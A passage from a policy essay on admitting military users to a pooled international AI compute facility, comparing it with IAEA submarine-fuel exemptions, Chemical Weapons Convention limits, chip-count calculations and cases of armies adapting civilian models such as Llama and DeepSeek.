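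OpenAI also kept some practical control. It planned to run the models only in the cloud, with its own safety filters and security-cleared engineers involved. After criticism, it added an explicit clause against deliberate surveillance of Americans and said the Pentagon's intelligence agencies would need a separate agreement. Amodei told his staff the safety arrangements were "safety theater", though as a competitor he was not a neutral judge. xAI had reportedly accepted the lawful-use wording for classified systems a few days earlier.

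The Pentagon signed a contract with OpenAI that mentioned the same two subjects, but it apparently would not sign one that let a supplier's judgement override its own view of what was lawful.

### Who decides what is forbidden

A facility that admitted armies but banned autonomous weapons would soon have to interpret the ban. Suppose a navy wants to train a model that recognises attacking drones on radar. On some ships a sailor will press the button to fire, but on others the gun will fire by itself because the crew has only a few seconds to respond. The training run is the same for both, and members may disagree about whether it is for a lifesaving defence or an autonomous weapon.

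Under the Space Station partners' approach, the navy's own government would decide whether a run was allowed, which comes close to "any lawful use". If the operator decided, the navy would complain about a veto, as Hegseth did. A panel that the members named in advance would be better than either, provided it ruled before the run began and could not reopen the question during a war.

The facility could avoid the worst disputes by refusing to support live military operations. It would train models and run analyses in a queue, without guaranteeing service at a particular hour, so nobody would need to contact Geneva during a battle. The navy could still take the finished model home and connect it to the gun. Discoverer's rule leaves the same gap for the drone maker.

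### What the operator can see

Anthropic could not check whether the Pentagon kept to the contract, and could find out about a forbidden use only if somebody told it. It could not read military users' prompts. Claude Gov, the version of Claude for national-security customers, recorded a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic could not see the scores.

Questioning military use was also risky for Anthropic. Michael said that an Anthropic executive, in a conversation with a software supplier, had questioned Claude's use in a military operation. The records do not show what worried the executive, and Amodei assured the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection. Michael still cited the question as evidence that the company was hostile, and the appeals court counted the dispute in the Pentagon's favour. A treaty should therefore require the operator to ask every user the same questions on a fixed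 schedule, so that no question looks like an accusation.

OpenAI's cleared engineers are a partial answer when the supplier and customer are from the same country, but such an arrangement would be much harder in a facility with rival members. A Chinese inspector could not expect to see classified American work, and other members would have little reason to trust an inspector whom the American government had cleared and could prosecute for talking. Limiting military users to unclassified work, as the EU's gigafactories may do, would let the operator at least look at the files, but it would also send the most worrying projects elsewhere.

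### A user that helps pay the bills

A pooled facility that enforced its conditions on a military user could lose one of its owners, not just a customer as Anthropic could. For example, a member government might pay 30 per cent of the budget and host one of the sites. If its defence ministry broke the rules and the operator suspended the ministry's account for six months, the government might stop paying. The other members would then have to raise their own contributions by about 43 per cent, shrink the facility or lift the suspension, and most would be tempted to lift it.

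The host government could also order local staff to keep the ministry's jobs running. Hegseth's threat to use the Defense Production Act shows that even a country with strong private property rights has laws that allow such orders. A treaty could declare the site immune from national orders, but the host would still have soldiers nearby to enforce them, and the other members' diplomats would have to object from a distance.

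Some precautions are cheap:

- Members could pay a year in advance, so that a suspended government had less money to withhold.
- The operator could suspend only the account that broke the rule. The country's universities and hospitals would keep their access, and their government would have less to be angry about.
- No member should host so much of the facility that the rest could not carry on without it.

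### The off switch

Michael first argued that Anthropic might shut Claude down or change its behaviour during a military operation. This was wrong, because Anthropic could not access, alter or stop a model after delivering it, and the Pentagon tested each new version before using it. The government later dropped the claim and argued instead that Anthropic might secretly tamper with a future version.

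The operator of a shared computing centre really could cut off a military user by cancelling a job or closing an account in seconds, as the operators of Vega and Discoverer already can. If uncertainty about a contract is enough to make a supplier a national-security risk, as the appeals court accepted, a defence ministry could easily say the same of a foreign-run facility that can cut it off. The Pentagon might then forbid its contractors to use the facility for defence work, even if its operator had never cancelled a military job.

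A facility that supplied only chips would be less worrying than Anthropic in one respect, because chips, unlike trained models, cannot refuse tasks. The facility would lose that advantage if it also supplied its own models with restrictions trained into them.

Any sensible ministry would keep its urgent work on machines it controls, if a global compute cap left it any. The Pentagon could break with Anthropic because, as Hegseth told Amodei, it had many other suppliers. A ministry with no alternative to the facility would fight much harder over every condition.

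### A treaty would change the argument

This was a dispute between one company and its own government, and much of it depended on American law. Lin's ruling relies heavily on the constitutional right to free speech, which would not help an international operator if a member cut its budget. Such an operator would usually have some immunity from national courts and would need its own tribunal.

A treaty would also remove the government's best objection, Hegseth's complaint that "unelected tech executives" were limiting the armed forces. If the United States had signed and ratified a ban on using shared machines for autonomous weapons, its elected leaders would have accepted the limit. The ban would be part of international law, so "any lawful use" would no longer obviously include that use. Governments would still argue over what the ban meant, but the operator would be applying a rule they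 had all agreed to.

Having many members helps too, because the others could back an operator that stood up to one of them. It helps less if that member is the country whose companies supply the chips.

### If a defence contract makes a company military

Because of the 2025 agreements, a user rule that refused every company with a defence contract would exclude Google, OpenAI and xAI, while Anthropic's position might depend on an American appeals court. The rule would also exclude much of the cloud industry, because Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle have shared a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $9 billion since 2022. Treating these companies like Chinese firms that sell AI to the Chinese army would be consistent, but it would leave a project meant to work at the frontier of AI without most of the American companies working there.

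The loss of its contracts would be an odd reason to admit Anthropic. Its models would be as useful to an army as before, and the company had been willing to support offensive cyber operations. The same rule would exclude OpenAI, which has similar models and a signed contract.

A limit on the share of income from military work would admit more companies. Anthropic's agreement was worth at most about $100 million a year, which must be less than 5 per cent of its revenue, since the company feared losing billions. Anthropic would probably pass a test like the one in CERN's fundraising policy, which excludes donors with significant income from the arms industry. But a small share of a large company's sales can still pay for a targeting system. The share also doesn't show what the company wants to run on the shared machines, which might be a safety test that every member would like to see.

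## Nuclear and chemical treaties: military work outside inspection or under it

The strongest argument against excluding armies from a pooled facility is that they would use their own machines instead, much as the Pentagon could break with Anthropic because it had other suppliers. The operator of shared machines at least knows which account is running a job and how many chips it uses. Other countries may know nothing about a cluster on an army base, and its chips could be the ones that matter most under a global compute cap.

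States have faced this problem with nuclear material and poison gas. The nuclear rules let a state withdraw some military material from inspection, while the chemical rules require inspections of military laboratories.

### The IAEA's two tests

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) helps states use nuclear technology and checks that they don't make bombs with it. Article II of its statute requires the agency to ensure, as far as it can, that its assistance "is not used in such a way as to further any military purpose", which rules out help with submarine fuel as well as bombs. Article III requires it to set up safeguards (accounting checks and inspections) that apply the same test to the materials, services, equipment, facilities and information it provides.

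The IAEA owns a reserve of up to 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium in Kazakhstan that resembles a pooled facility. A member can buy from it if the normal supply for its power stations fails. The member may not use this uranium in a submarine, but buying it could free the country's own uranium for one, much as country A in the three-country pool freed its own chips by moving its climate research onto its partners' chips.

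Most IAEA inspections are now based on the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968, which sets a narrower test. Each member without nuclear weapons signs a safeguards agreement based on a model text, INFCIRC/153. Under that text, safeguards cover the material in "all peaceful nuclear activities", and their only purpose is to verify that none of it goes into nuclear explosives. The treaty allows submarine reactors because they are not explosives, but the ordinary inspections don't cover them because they are not a peaceful activity.

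A navy can get no help from the IAEA with its reactor fuel, but it can withdraw fuel it obtains elsewhere from inspection. A compute treaty that copied both rules would deny the military time on the shared machines and leave the military's own chips uninspected.

### Paragraph 14, step by step

Paragraph 14 of the model agreement sets out how a state withdraws the material. VCDNP (2023), a Vienna research centre on disarmament, traces it to Committee 22, the group of governments that negotiated the model for the IAEA's Board. The NPT did not prohibit military uses other than explosives, so the committee needed a procedure for them. It works like this:

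1. The state tells the IAEA about the military activity. It must make clear that the activity breaks no earlier promise to keep this material in peaceful use, such as a promise to the country that sold it. It must also make clear that it will not use the material for nuclear explosives while safeguards are off.
2. The state and the IAEA make an arrangement that identifies, as far as possible, the period or circumstances in which safeguards will not apply.
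3. During that time, the state keeps the IAEA informed of the total quantity and composition of the material outside safeguards, and of any exports.
4. Safeguards apply again as soon as the material returns to a peaceful activity.

The IAEA has to agree to the arrangement, but only on matters such as timing, procedure and reporting. It does not approve the military activity or receive classified information about it. The agency can insist on better reports before it agrees, but it cannot refuse because it objects to the military use, such as a submarine.

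The text does not specify when the military activity begins. If it begins when the navy loads fuel into a reactor, inspectors can follow the uranium through enrichment and manufacture. A state might argue that making naval fuel is already part of the military activity, which would exempt a whole factory from inspection.

Rauf, a former IAEA official, argues in *Addressing the Challenges of Nuclear Submarine* (2026) that the three current submarine programmes in states without nuclear weapons will exploit critical weaknesses in the safeguards system. He puts the material involved at several thousand kilograms, some of it weapons-grade uranium enriched to between 93 and 97.3 per cent. The IAEA treats 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium as roughly enough for a first bomb, so one tonne enriched to 93 per cent would be enough for about 37.

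### Australia, Brazil and South Korea

No state appears ever to have completed a paragraph 14 arrangement, but Australia may become the first. Under AUKUS, a 2021 pact with Britain and the United States, it plans to replace six diesel submarines with eight nuclear-powered ones that carry conventional weapons. In a statement on the 2023 AUKUS announcement, the IAEA's director general said that Article 14 of Australia's agreement allows this if Australia makes an arrangement with the agency (IAEA 2023).

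Almost five years after the pact, the talks were still going on. *Agenda item 11* (Australian Permanent Mission in Vienna, 2026), a joint statement by the three partners in June, reports another round in Australia that March, which covered how to inspect the new naval sites and account for the material there. IAEA inspectors had also visited relevant places and taken environmental samples. The partners say that throughout the submarines' lives the IAEA will be able to confirm that no declared material has gone missing, that nobody has misused a declared facility, and that Australia has no undeclared nuclear material or activities. That would be a much better result than paragraph 14 requires, but the forecast comes from the governments that want the submarines.

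Australia has some reason to finish the talks. Its agreement with Britain and the United States lets them transfer nuclear material only once the arrangement is in place, according to another statement from the Australian Permanent Mission in Vienna. The fuel will also arrive in welded reactor units, which are hard to open unnoticed.

Brazil, which is building its own submarine, has a slightly different safeguards agreement, shared with Argentina, their joint inspection agency and the IAEA. As IAEA (2024) summarises it, Article 13 covers nuclear propulsion and the operation of vehicles, including submarines and prototypes, whereas paragraph 14 covers any military use the treaty doesn't forbid. Article 13 also provides for "special procedures" instead of simply switching safeguards off. Japan's *Statement by Minister SHIMIZU Chitaru at the IAEA Board of Governors Meeting* (Shimizu, 2025) acknowledged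 that the technical talks had accelerated and that the IAEA regularly checked design information. There is no great hurry, since *Brazil Nuclear Submarine Delayed to 2038 as Funding Falls Short* (Petrov, 2026) reports that the boat is 13 years late and the navy wants another $194 million a year.

South Korea, the newest applicant, notified the IAEA in September 2026 that it wanted to begin Article 14 consultations, according to The Korea Times' *IAEA says Korea notifies intent to consult on safeguards arrangement* (2026). The United States had approved South Korea's submarine plan the previous November, but nobody has settled who will supply the fuel.

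The Australian Permanent Mission in Vienna's *IAEA Board of Governors 2026* (2026) shows that by November 2026 each of the three programmes had its own item on the Board's agenda. The main dispute was over who decides. China's ambassador argued on 18 November that the Board and all member states should settle how the IAEA monitors South Korea's fuel, according to Alaska Native News' *US backs IAEA authority to negotiate South Korean submarine safeguards* (2026). The United States replied that the IAEA already has the authority to negotiate such arrangements. In Australia's case, the director general will send the finished text to the Board "for appropriate action", which could mean a vote or just an acknowledgement.

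China has a point about precedent, though it also has an obvious interest in delaying submarines that would operate near its coast. InDepthNews argues that the arrangements with Australia and Brazil will affect every later state without nuclear weapons that wants naval reactors. It adds that the AUKUS partners at first claimed the right to set the standard themselves. The committee wrote paragraph 14 more than fifty years ago, and governments still disagree about who has to approve its use. A compute treaty with a military exemption should at least specify who votes on the exemption.

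### One tonne of nerve agent

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans chemical weapons, even for armies. But an army needs to know whether its masks and detectors would work in a gas attack, and the surest test uses the real agent. The convention therefore allows work for "protective purposes", meaning those directly related to protection against toxic chemicals and chemical weapons.

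It controls this work mainly by quantity. The most dangerous agents, such as sarin, VX and mustard gas, are on a list called Schedule 1. A member may make or hold them only for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes, within these limits:

| | Limit |
|---|---|
| All Schedule 1 agents a country holds at any time for permitted purposes | 1 tonne |
| Amount it may acquire in a year | 1 tonne |
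| Reaction vessels at its single small-scale production facility | 100 litres each, and 500 litres in total for those over 5 litres |
| One other facility for protective work | 10 kilograms a year |
| Each other research, medical or pharmaceutical facility making more than 100 grams | 10 kilograms a year |

The country declares these facilities, reports each year on what they made and used, and admits inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). The single small-scale facility must not set up its production lines to run continuously. Members also report annually on their national protection programmes. A defence laboratory can therefore make nerve agent lawfully, but international inspectors check how much it makes.

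A tonne of VX could in theory kill millions of people, but it would not last long in a war. Russia declared about 40,000 tonnes of chemical agents when it joined the Chemical Weapons Convention. A laboratory testing gas masks needs so much less than an army would need for a campaign that inspectors can learn a lot about a state's intentions by weighing its stocks.

The system is much weaker at finding what a country doesn't declare. Syria joined in 2013 and handed over about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, but inspectors kept finding gaps in its declaration. In 2018, a year after the OPCW confirmed the destruction of Russia's declared stockpile, someone used a Novichok nerve agent in the English city of Salisbury. Britain blamed Russia, which denied it. Novichok agents were not added to Schedule 1 until 2020.

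The convention provides for challenge inspections in such cases. Any member can demand one anywhere on another member's territory. The other member cannot refuse, although it may protect secrets unrelated to the treaty. No member is known to have demanded a challenge inspection, perhaps because governments worry about retaliation or the embarrassment of finding nothing.

### 50,000 exempt chips

Suppose a compute treaty bans training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, which is a hundred times the limit in the draft by Scher and colleagues and about five times the compute used to train GPT-4. To get military leaders' consent, the drafters add a version of paragraph 14 that lets each country keep 50,000 military chips outside inspection.

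Assume that each chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, about as many as an H100, that the army achieves 40 per cent of this on average, and that all the chips can work on the same run:

50,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per second

10²⁶ ÷ (2 × 10¹⁹) = 5 × 10⁶ seconds, or about 58 days

The army could reach the limit in two months and make six such runs a year. Yet 50,000 chips are only about a quarter of one per cent of the 20.2 million in Epoch AI's count. At the 2025 prices in the draft by Scher and colleagues they would cost roughly $1.6 billion, which a large defence ministry could afford. An exemption would have to be far smaller to protect the limit:

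| Training limit | Time for 50,000 exempt chips to reach it | Number of exempt chips that would need a full year |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 14 hours | About 80 |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 6 days | About 800 |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 58 days | About 7,900 |

The third assumption is the most doubtful. If the army spread its chips over ten bases with slow connections, a single run would take longer, perhaps much longer. But an H100 works about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with the 16-bit numbers behind the 10¹⁵ figure, which could cut the 58 days to a month. Algorithms also improve, and Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, two years after signature the same chips would need less than a week to train an equally capable model.

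The exemption need not release the army from the training limit. Paragraph 14 still forbids a state to make bombs with its submarine fuel, and the compute version could still forbid runs above 10²⁶ FLOP on exempt chips. However, nobody could check whether the army was obeying that limit.

Secrecy is also harder to tolerate for chips than for naval fuel. To make a bomb from a welded reactor, a navy would have to take the submarine out of service, cut the reactor open and chemically process the fuel. An army could switch a chip from forecasting spare parts to training a forbidden model in minutes. Inspectors can examine the fuel when it comes back from a submarine and compare it with the records, but a returned chip looks the same whatever it has computed, unless it has kept a log that the army could not alter. By the time the chip is returned, the army may also have stored a copy of the model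 on a few disks in another building.

### Military chips in the draft AI treaties

The draft by Scher and colleagues does not distinguish between military and civilian clusters in its main provisions, so its limit of 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities would also apply to armies. The *Summary* (2026) from their employer, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes duties to consolidate and monitor large clusters, monitor the chip supply chain, and help verify how states use the chips. It has no military exception to any of these duties.

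If the states kept to that, inspectors would initially have continuing physical access to an army's chips. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that one drawback of their plan is that verification could leak sensitive information. They also worry about secret state-run sites. They think large ones probably don't exist yet, but that governments may build them as they realize how superintelligence would affect their power.

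*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, a draft on the Effective Altruism Forum, is more explicit, because its general obligation refers to "civilian or military development". Its weakness is that it defines FLOP as operations on 32-bit numbers, while developers now do most of their training with shorter ones. A defence ministry might argue that its huge training run had used hardly any FLOP under that definition.

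*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* is a third draft, published on the publicity site for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book on AI risk. According to its introduction, different treaties are expected to cover different parts of the problem. Military chips could easily end up in a separate treaty, which would probably take longer to negotiate than the civilian one. Armies would then be exempt until it came into force, even though nobody had voted to exempt them.

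Getting states to sign a treaty with no military exemption is harder than drafting one. The NPT lets its five recognised nuclear powers keep their weapons, and they choose which of their civilian sites to offer for inspection. Scher and colleagues would make the United States and China the first members of the council governing their proposed agreement. Both have large militaries that want AI, and they would be well placed to secure similar privileges for themselves.

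### The chemical model, with chips instead of litres

A compute treaty based on the chemical rules would let each country keep a declared military site with a limited number of chips, which foreign inspectors would count. If the limit were 5,000 chips, a site at the limit would need 19 months to perform 10²⁶ FLOP under the same assumptions as before, and inspectors would have many chances to notice.

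The limit on reaction vessels is worth copying too. A 100-litre vessel can make enough agent for a laboratory but is awkward for filling bombs, and an inspector can check the limit just by measuring the vessel. The equivalent for chips is a limit on how many can exchange data at high speed. If the army had to divide its 5,000 chips into groups of 64 with slow links between them, each group could run a trained model to translate messages or sort images. A group would need more than 120 years to perform 10²⁶ FLOP on its own. But engineers are getting better at training over slow links, so the inspectors would have to revise the permitted speeds from time to time.

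The comparison works fairly well if members mainly fear very large training runs, because the size of a run is then a good guide to its danger. It fails for most ordinary military uses. A model that recognises tanks may need only a few dozen chips for a week, well within any allowance. Members who want to limit those uses need some other rule.

Armies would also resist a chip ceiling much harder than they resisted the chemical treaty. By the time governments signed that treaty, many of their generals saw poison gas as unreliable and not very useful. Most generals don't think that about AI, and they would see a ceiling of 5,000 chips as a limit on how well they could fight.

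### What admission would let inspectors see

Admitting armies to the pool seems an easier way to observe military computing. They join voluntarily, the operator already keeps records of every job, and no inspector has to enter a base. An army that gets the compute it needs from the pool may also build fewer clusters of its own.

But the army chooses which work to run in the pool. Suppose it has 50,000 chips at home and receives 2,000 in the pool. The operator can then watch less than 4 per cent of the army's computing. The army will use the pool for its least sensitive work, such as the spare-parts forecast, and keep its targeting models at home. Other members might even feel safer than they should, because the military work they have seen looked harmless.

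Members would also be paying for the military's use of the pool. If renting a chip costs $2 an hour, 2,000 chips for a year are worth about $35 million, and an army that moves that much routine work to the pool frees 2,000 chips at home for other work. A rival army would ask for the same allocation. Both might then have more computing power but no more security, partly at the expense of members with hardly any army.

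Civilian nuclear assistance has helped a country develop a nuclear explosive at least once. Canada supplied India with a research reactor in the 1950s, and the United States supplied heavy water for it, both on the understanding that India would use them peacefully. India made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test in that reactor and called the test a peaceful explosion. The suppliers knew about the reactor but had no inspectors there who could have raised the alarm.

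The case for admission is stronger for an army that has no large cluster of its own. If a small country's defence ministry did all its serious computing in the pool, the operator would see nearly all of that work. The same would be true of every army if the treaty made the pool the only lawful place for large clusters. Without such a rule, the case is strongest for the armies that worry other members least and weak for the American and Chinese armies, which can keep their sensitive work on their own clusters.

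The members could admit only armies that declare every military chip and let inspectors count them. That would be a real gain, but it would come from the declarations and inspections rather than from the computing time. It is unclear whether armies would accept inspection without being offered computing time.

### Excluded from the pool, but inspected

A treaty could legally limit the pool to civilian work in one chapter, as the IAEA's statute does for its assistance, and open armies' own chips to inspectors in another, as the Chemical Weapons Convention does for defence laboratories. The operator would never have to run a military job, so the pool could keep the trust that Ellis values at CERN. The inspectors would work for a separate body, so they would not need the goodwill of armies as customers.

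Inspectors could do a lot without reading the army's data. They need to know how many chips there are and whether many of them are working together on one training run. Scher and colleagues would similarly start by checking whether chips are training a new model or running an existing one. They hope tamper-resistant mechanisms in the chips will later reduce the need for visits. Power use and network traffic give some of the same information. An army might disguise a training run as ordinary use, so the method needs to be tested by people trying to cheat it.

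Militaries have accepted comparable inspections of much more sensitive equipment. New START, which limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons from 2011, let each side inspect the other's bases up to 18 times a year. Inspectors counted the warheads on a missile, which were covered to hide their design.

The chemical treaty's rules on protecting secrets would need changes. In a challenge inspection, the host may log off its computers before the inspectors come in, which is sensible in a chemical plant but would defeat the purpose of inspecting a data centre. Inspectors may also wait up to 108 hours between arriving in the country and entering the site. In that time, 50,000 chips could perform almost 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, several times the limit that Scher and colleagues propose. Monitoring equipment that stays on the site would therefore matter more than surprise visits.

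It is harder to give armies a reason to accept the treaty. A defence ministry would lose access to the pool, and foreigners would count its chips. In return, the drafters can mainly offer it the right to count its rivals' chips too. A similar exchange was enough for Washington and Moscow for about a decade, when each had a large arsenal that the other wanted to count. A country with few military chips would also gain, since it would learn about its neighbours' clusters while revealing little. The country with the biggest lead would gain least and might sign only if it were allowed a higher ceiling.

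Inspections of this kind also depend on relations between the governments. Inspections under New START stopped during the pandemic in 2020 and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, during the war in Ukraine, and the treaty expired in February 2026. If a member of a compute treaty shut inspectors out of its military sites, the other members could stop deliveries of new chips to it or suspend its access to the shared pool. Stopping deliveries would affect its army directly, while suspending access would mostly affect its universities and hospitals, because the army was never allowed to use the pool.

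## Four admission rules applied to the same applicants

Inspectors can count an army's chips, but a pooled facility still has to decide who may use its own machines. The four basic rules often give different answers for the same applicant, and the exact wording matters. For this comparison, assume the following versions:

- The user rule refuses armed forces, defence ministries, intelligence services and arms makers, along with any company in the same group as an arms maker.
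- The purpose rule uses CERN's wording and refuses "work for military requirements".
- The separation rule requires separate staff, data and networks for the civilian part of a mixed organisation.
- The publication rule covers all the results, including any trained model.

The facility also refuses any applicant that withholds information a rule requires.

| Applicant | User rule | Purpose rule | Separation rule | Publication rule |
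|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defence ministry training a targeting model | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse, unless it releases the model |
| Military hospital training a diagnostic model | Refuse | Cannot decide | Refuse | Admit |
| Intelligence service that will not describe its work | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| National cyber-defence agency | Depends on its parent body | Cannot decide | Admit, if apart from any spy agency | Admit, with a delay for repairs |
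| Airliner division of a state-owned aerospace group | Refuse | Admit | Admit after an audit | Refuse, unless it releases the model |
| University laboratory with one defence grant | Admit | Admit, unless the job is for the grant | Admit, if it can keep the grant's work apart | Admit |
| Commercial AI developer that sells one model to everyone | Admit | Cannot decide | Refuse | Refuse, unless it releases the model |

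The intelligence service fails every test. The targeting model also fails them all in practice, because releasing it would let the ministry's enemies study how to fool it. The other five applicants are harder to judge.

### Where the rules disagree

Suppose the military hospital wants a model that finds pneumonia in chest scans. The work looks civilian because soldiers get pneumonia like anyone else. But the army runs the hospital partly to get soldiers back on duty, so a strict reader could call the model a military requirement. Real requests are just as ambiguous. Prokerala's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026), which summarises a report by two US House committees, describes a notice in which the Chinese military sought an AI model to help write medical records and make clinical decisions, something any large hospital might have sought.

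The publication rule gives the most sensible answer here. If the hospital releases the model, civilian hospitals in every member state can use it. The hospital would not have to release its patients' scans.

The purpose rule fails for the cyber-defence agency because defenders practise by attacking. Another notice in the same House report called for the Chinese model DeepSeek to support "intelligent attack" at a military cyber range, where staff train on simulated networks. The committees did not identify a live operation that used the model.

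The airliner division fares worst under the user rule and best under the purpose rule. It would probably fail the publication rule for a commercial reason, since publishing its airflow model would let Airbus and Boeing download it. A publication rule therefore excludes a lot of ordinary industry along with the secret military work.

The university laboratory is a hard case because its projects are difficult to separate. Suppose it has twelve people, a defence grant for recognising vehicles in infrared pictures, and a conservation project that does the same for deer, and it requests compute for the conservation project. The purpose rule admits that job, although most of the code will also work on vehicles. The separation rule would require different staff and computers for each project, which a group of twelve can hardly provide. A good civilian reputation doesn't rule out military work, since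 McFaul and colleagues found that some research institutions without well-documented defence links win Chinese army contracts for AI products with clear military applications.

The user rule admits the laboratory and the commercial developer only because this version doesn't count defence contracts. If it counted all of them, it would exclude both applicants.

The French company Mistral is an example of a developer that has both civilian and military customers. It took part in an early pilot that gave start-ups access to the EU's supercomputers, according to *EU to expand support for AI startups to tap its supercomputers* (2023). In January 2026 France's armed forces ministry signed a framework agreement for Mistral's models and services. The agreement covers the forces and affiliated bodies, from the Atomic Energy Commission to the navy's hydrographic service, according to The Star's *France's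 armed forces ministry awards Mistral AI framework agreement* (2026). Mistral AI's *Government of Luxembourg integrates AI solutions across government operations* (2026) announced a partnership for civil government and public research, with a separate contract for Luxembourg's armed forces.

Separate contracts do not require separate models. Mistral could keep its military sales staff in another building and still give both customers the same file, so the separation rule would not change what either receives. There is no evidence that the French army's models came from the shared European machines. In CoreWeave's *Mistral AI Unlocks 2.5x Faster Training Speeds*, Mistral's technology chief says the company trained its models entirely on the infrastructure of CoreWeave, an American cloud provider. If Mistral had trained them on the shared machines, it would have been hard to say which rule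 it had broken.

### What the facility must know, and who can tell it

A user rule requires the facility to know who the applicant is, who owns it and whom it works for. Company registers cover the first two fairly well. Member governments and published army contracts can supply part of the third.

Institutions barred by a user rule usually get around it by having an acceptable institution apply for them. *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, by McFaul and Bresnick, describes a July 2024 tender in which a Chinese army unit asked an outside supplier for 10 million core hours on a supercomputer cluster, equal to about 1,140 processor cores running for a year. The supplier also had to be able to provide Nvidia chips restricted by American export rules. The tender does not show who supplied the time, or whether anyone did, but a university or cloud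 company with no military owner could have applied for it.

Private ownership is also weak evidence that a company does no military work. *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, from the Jamestown Foundation, an American research group, finds that private companies won most of the Chinese army's contracts for DeepSeek-based tools. One of the largest went to Shanxi 100 Trust, a wholly private firm that may work on classified projects. The facility could require every applicant to name the customer for each job, and treat a false answer as grounds for exclusion. That would deter a company with a long-term interest in the facility more than a new front company. A list of names can easily fail, as it did when a Chinese defence university bought American parts under another name.

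A purpose rule depends mostly on information that only the applicant has. At Leonardo, a EuroHPC supercomputer in Italy, experts review the scientific merit of each proposal and a technical assessment checks whether the job suits the machine, according to *LEONARDO* (2023). Such reviewers can spot bad science, but they are less likely to notice that a truthful proposal has left out a customer. An applicant can describe a vehicle-recognition model as traffic research, for instance, and the description may even be accurate. India similarly described its 1974 nuclear test as a peaceful explosion.

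A separation rule needs much more evidence: staff lists, network logs and a record of where copies of the model go. Independent auditors can collect it if the applicant and its government give them access. The audit has to continue after the job ends, because the easiest way to evade the rule is to train the model on the civilian side and hand it over later.

Armies may willingly keep their networks separate and still benefit from civilian work. According to ChinaTechNews' *Chinese military used OpenAI, Anthropic AI outputs to train their defence systems* (2026), researchers in a Chinese military intelligence and cyber unit considered outside AI models unsuitable for handling classified information. They used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to summarise software code, then trained a domestic model on the summaries. The finished system could run entirely inside military networks, so the unit protected its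 secrets while still benefiting from the American model's capabilities.

A publication rule is the easiest to check, since anyone can see whether a user has released the results, but it has to say what counts as a result. In 2024 four European start-ups won a total of 8 million hours on Leonardo and a Finnish machine, LUMI. ANSA (2024) reports that they were expected to release their models for non-commercial use or publish their research findings. A company that chose to publish its findings could keep the model private. The non-commercial condition would not clearly exclude an army, because an army that uses a model to analyse satellite pictures isn't selling anything.

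If the user does publish the model, the rule has worked as intended and every army can download it.

### When the military use comes after training

A purpose rule assumes that the work has a purpose when the facility admits it. That is reasonable for a missile simulation, but a general-purpose language model can later translate, write software, answer medical questions or summarise intelligence reports. Its developer may have no military customer during training and get one a year later. If that happens, the application was still truthful, and even an operator who knew all the facts at the time would have admitted the job.

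Shared machines already run this kind of work. EuroHPC JU's *Velvet* describes a family of language models trained on Leonardo and a further award of 4 million node hours for a more capable version. The stated aim, to increase Europe's capacity and sovereignty in AI, does not identify the models' eventual users.

BLOOM is the clearest case of later military interest in a model trained on a public computer. BigScience, an international group of researchers, trained this open model on Jean Zay, a French public supercomputer, using time from the national computing agency (*BLOOM*, 2022). The group attached a licence to keep the model out of high-risk areas such as law enforcement and healthcare, according to *Large Language Models for Forecasting and Anomaly Detection* (2024). The licence does not seem to have named military intelligence as one of these areas.

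*Artificial Eyes* (Haver, 2025) reports that China's Academy of Military Sciences named BLOOM in a patent application filed in December 2024. The proposed system would use English-language websites to write Chinese news briefs for intelligence analysts. The application also names Meta's Llama and several Chinese models, so it does not prove that anyone built the system with BLOOM. Haver thinks it very likely that the army and China's defence industry have used BigScience's models in intelligence tools. Even so, the French operators would have had no reason to refuse the original training run.

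An explicit ban on military use may make little difference. Llama's licence forbade it, but researchers at the same academy adapted a version with 13 billion parameters (the numbers that a model learns in training) into ChatBIT, a model for military questions and open-source intelligence. Jamestown Foundation's *PRC Adapts Meta's Llama for Military and Security AI Applications* also describes work at AVIC, where researchers used Llama 2 to plan radar jamming in a simulated air battle and their scores rose by about 25 to 31 per cent. The licence did not stop weapons researchers from using the model, although these demonstrations, by people with an interest in good results, do not show that the tools work in combat. As RSIS (2025) points out, users can modify a model beyond its original purpose once the developer has released it.

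Adapting a model is also very cheap compared with training it. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations for each parameter and each token, a word or piece of a word. The Llama model learned from a trillion tokens:

6 × (13 × 10⁹) × 10¹² ≈ 8 × 10²² FLOP

One H100 at half speed would need about five years for the civilian stage of training. If an army then trained the model further on 100 million tokens of its own documents, perhaps a thousand books, that would take one ten-thousandth of the computing, or a little over four hours on the same chip. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would leave a single chip unmonitored, so its inspectors and the pooled facility's operators might see only the civilian stage.

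The Chinese army's requests for DeepSeek show the range of uses one civilian model can have. FDD's *China's Military Reportedly Deploys DeepSeek AI for Non-Combat Duties* (2025) reports that the army started with non-combat roles while examining whether the model could help in combat. McFaul and Bresnick found later tenders for DeepSeek in translation, flight-path analysis and the control of groups of unmanned vehicles. Another military request was for DeepSeek and three other Chinese model families to run on an internal network with no internet connection, where their developers could not see or stop what the models were used for.

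A tender shows what an army wants, not necessarily what it has. Taipei Times (2025) reports that Reuters could not verify all the tenders the Jamestown Foundation had seen. The foundation counted only dozens of documents naming DeepSeek in six months, on a platform that posts around 25,000 notices a day. Some Chinese military researchers also doubt that the model is reliable enough, and complain that one version sometimes assigns targets too aggressively.

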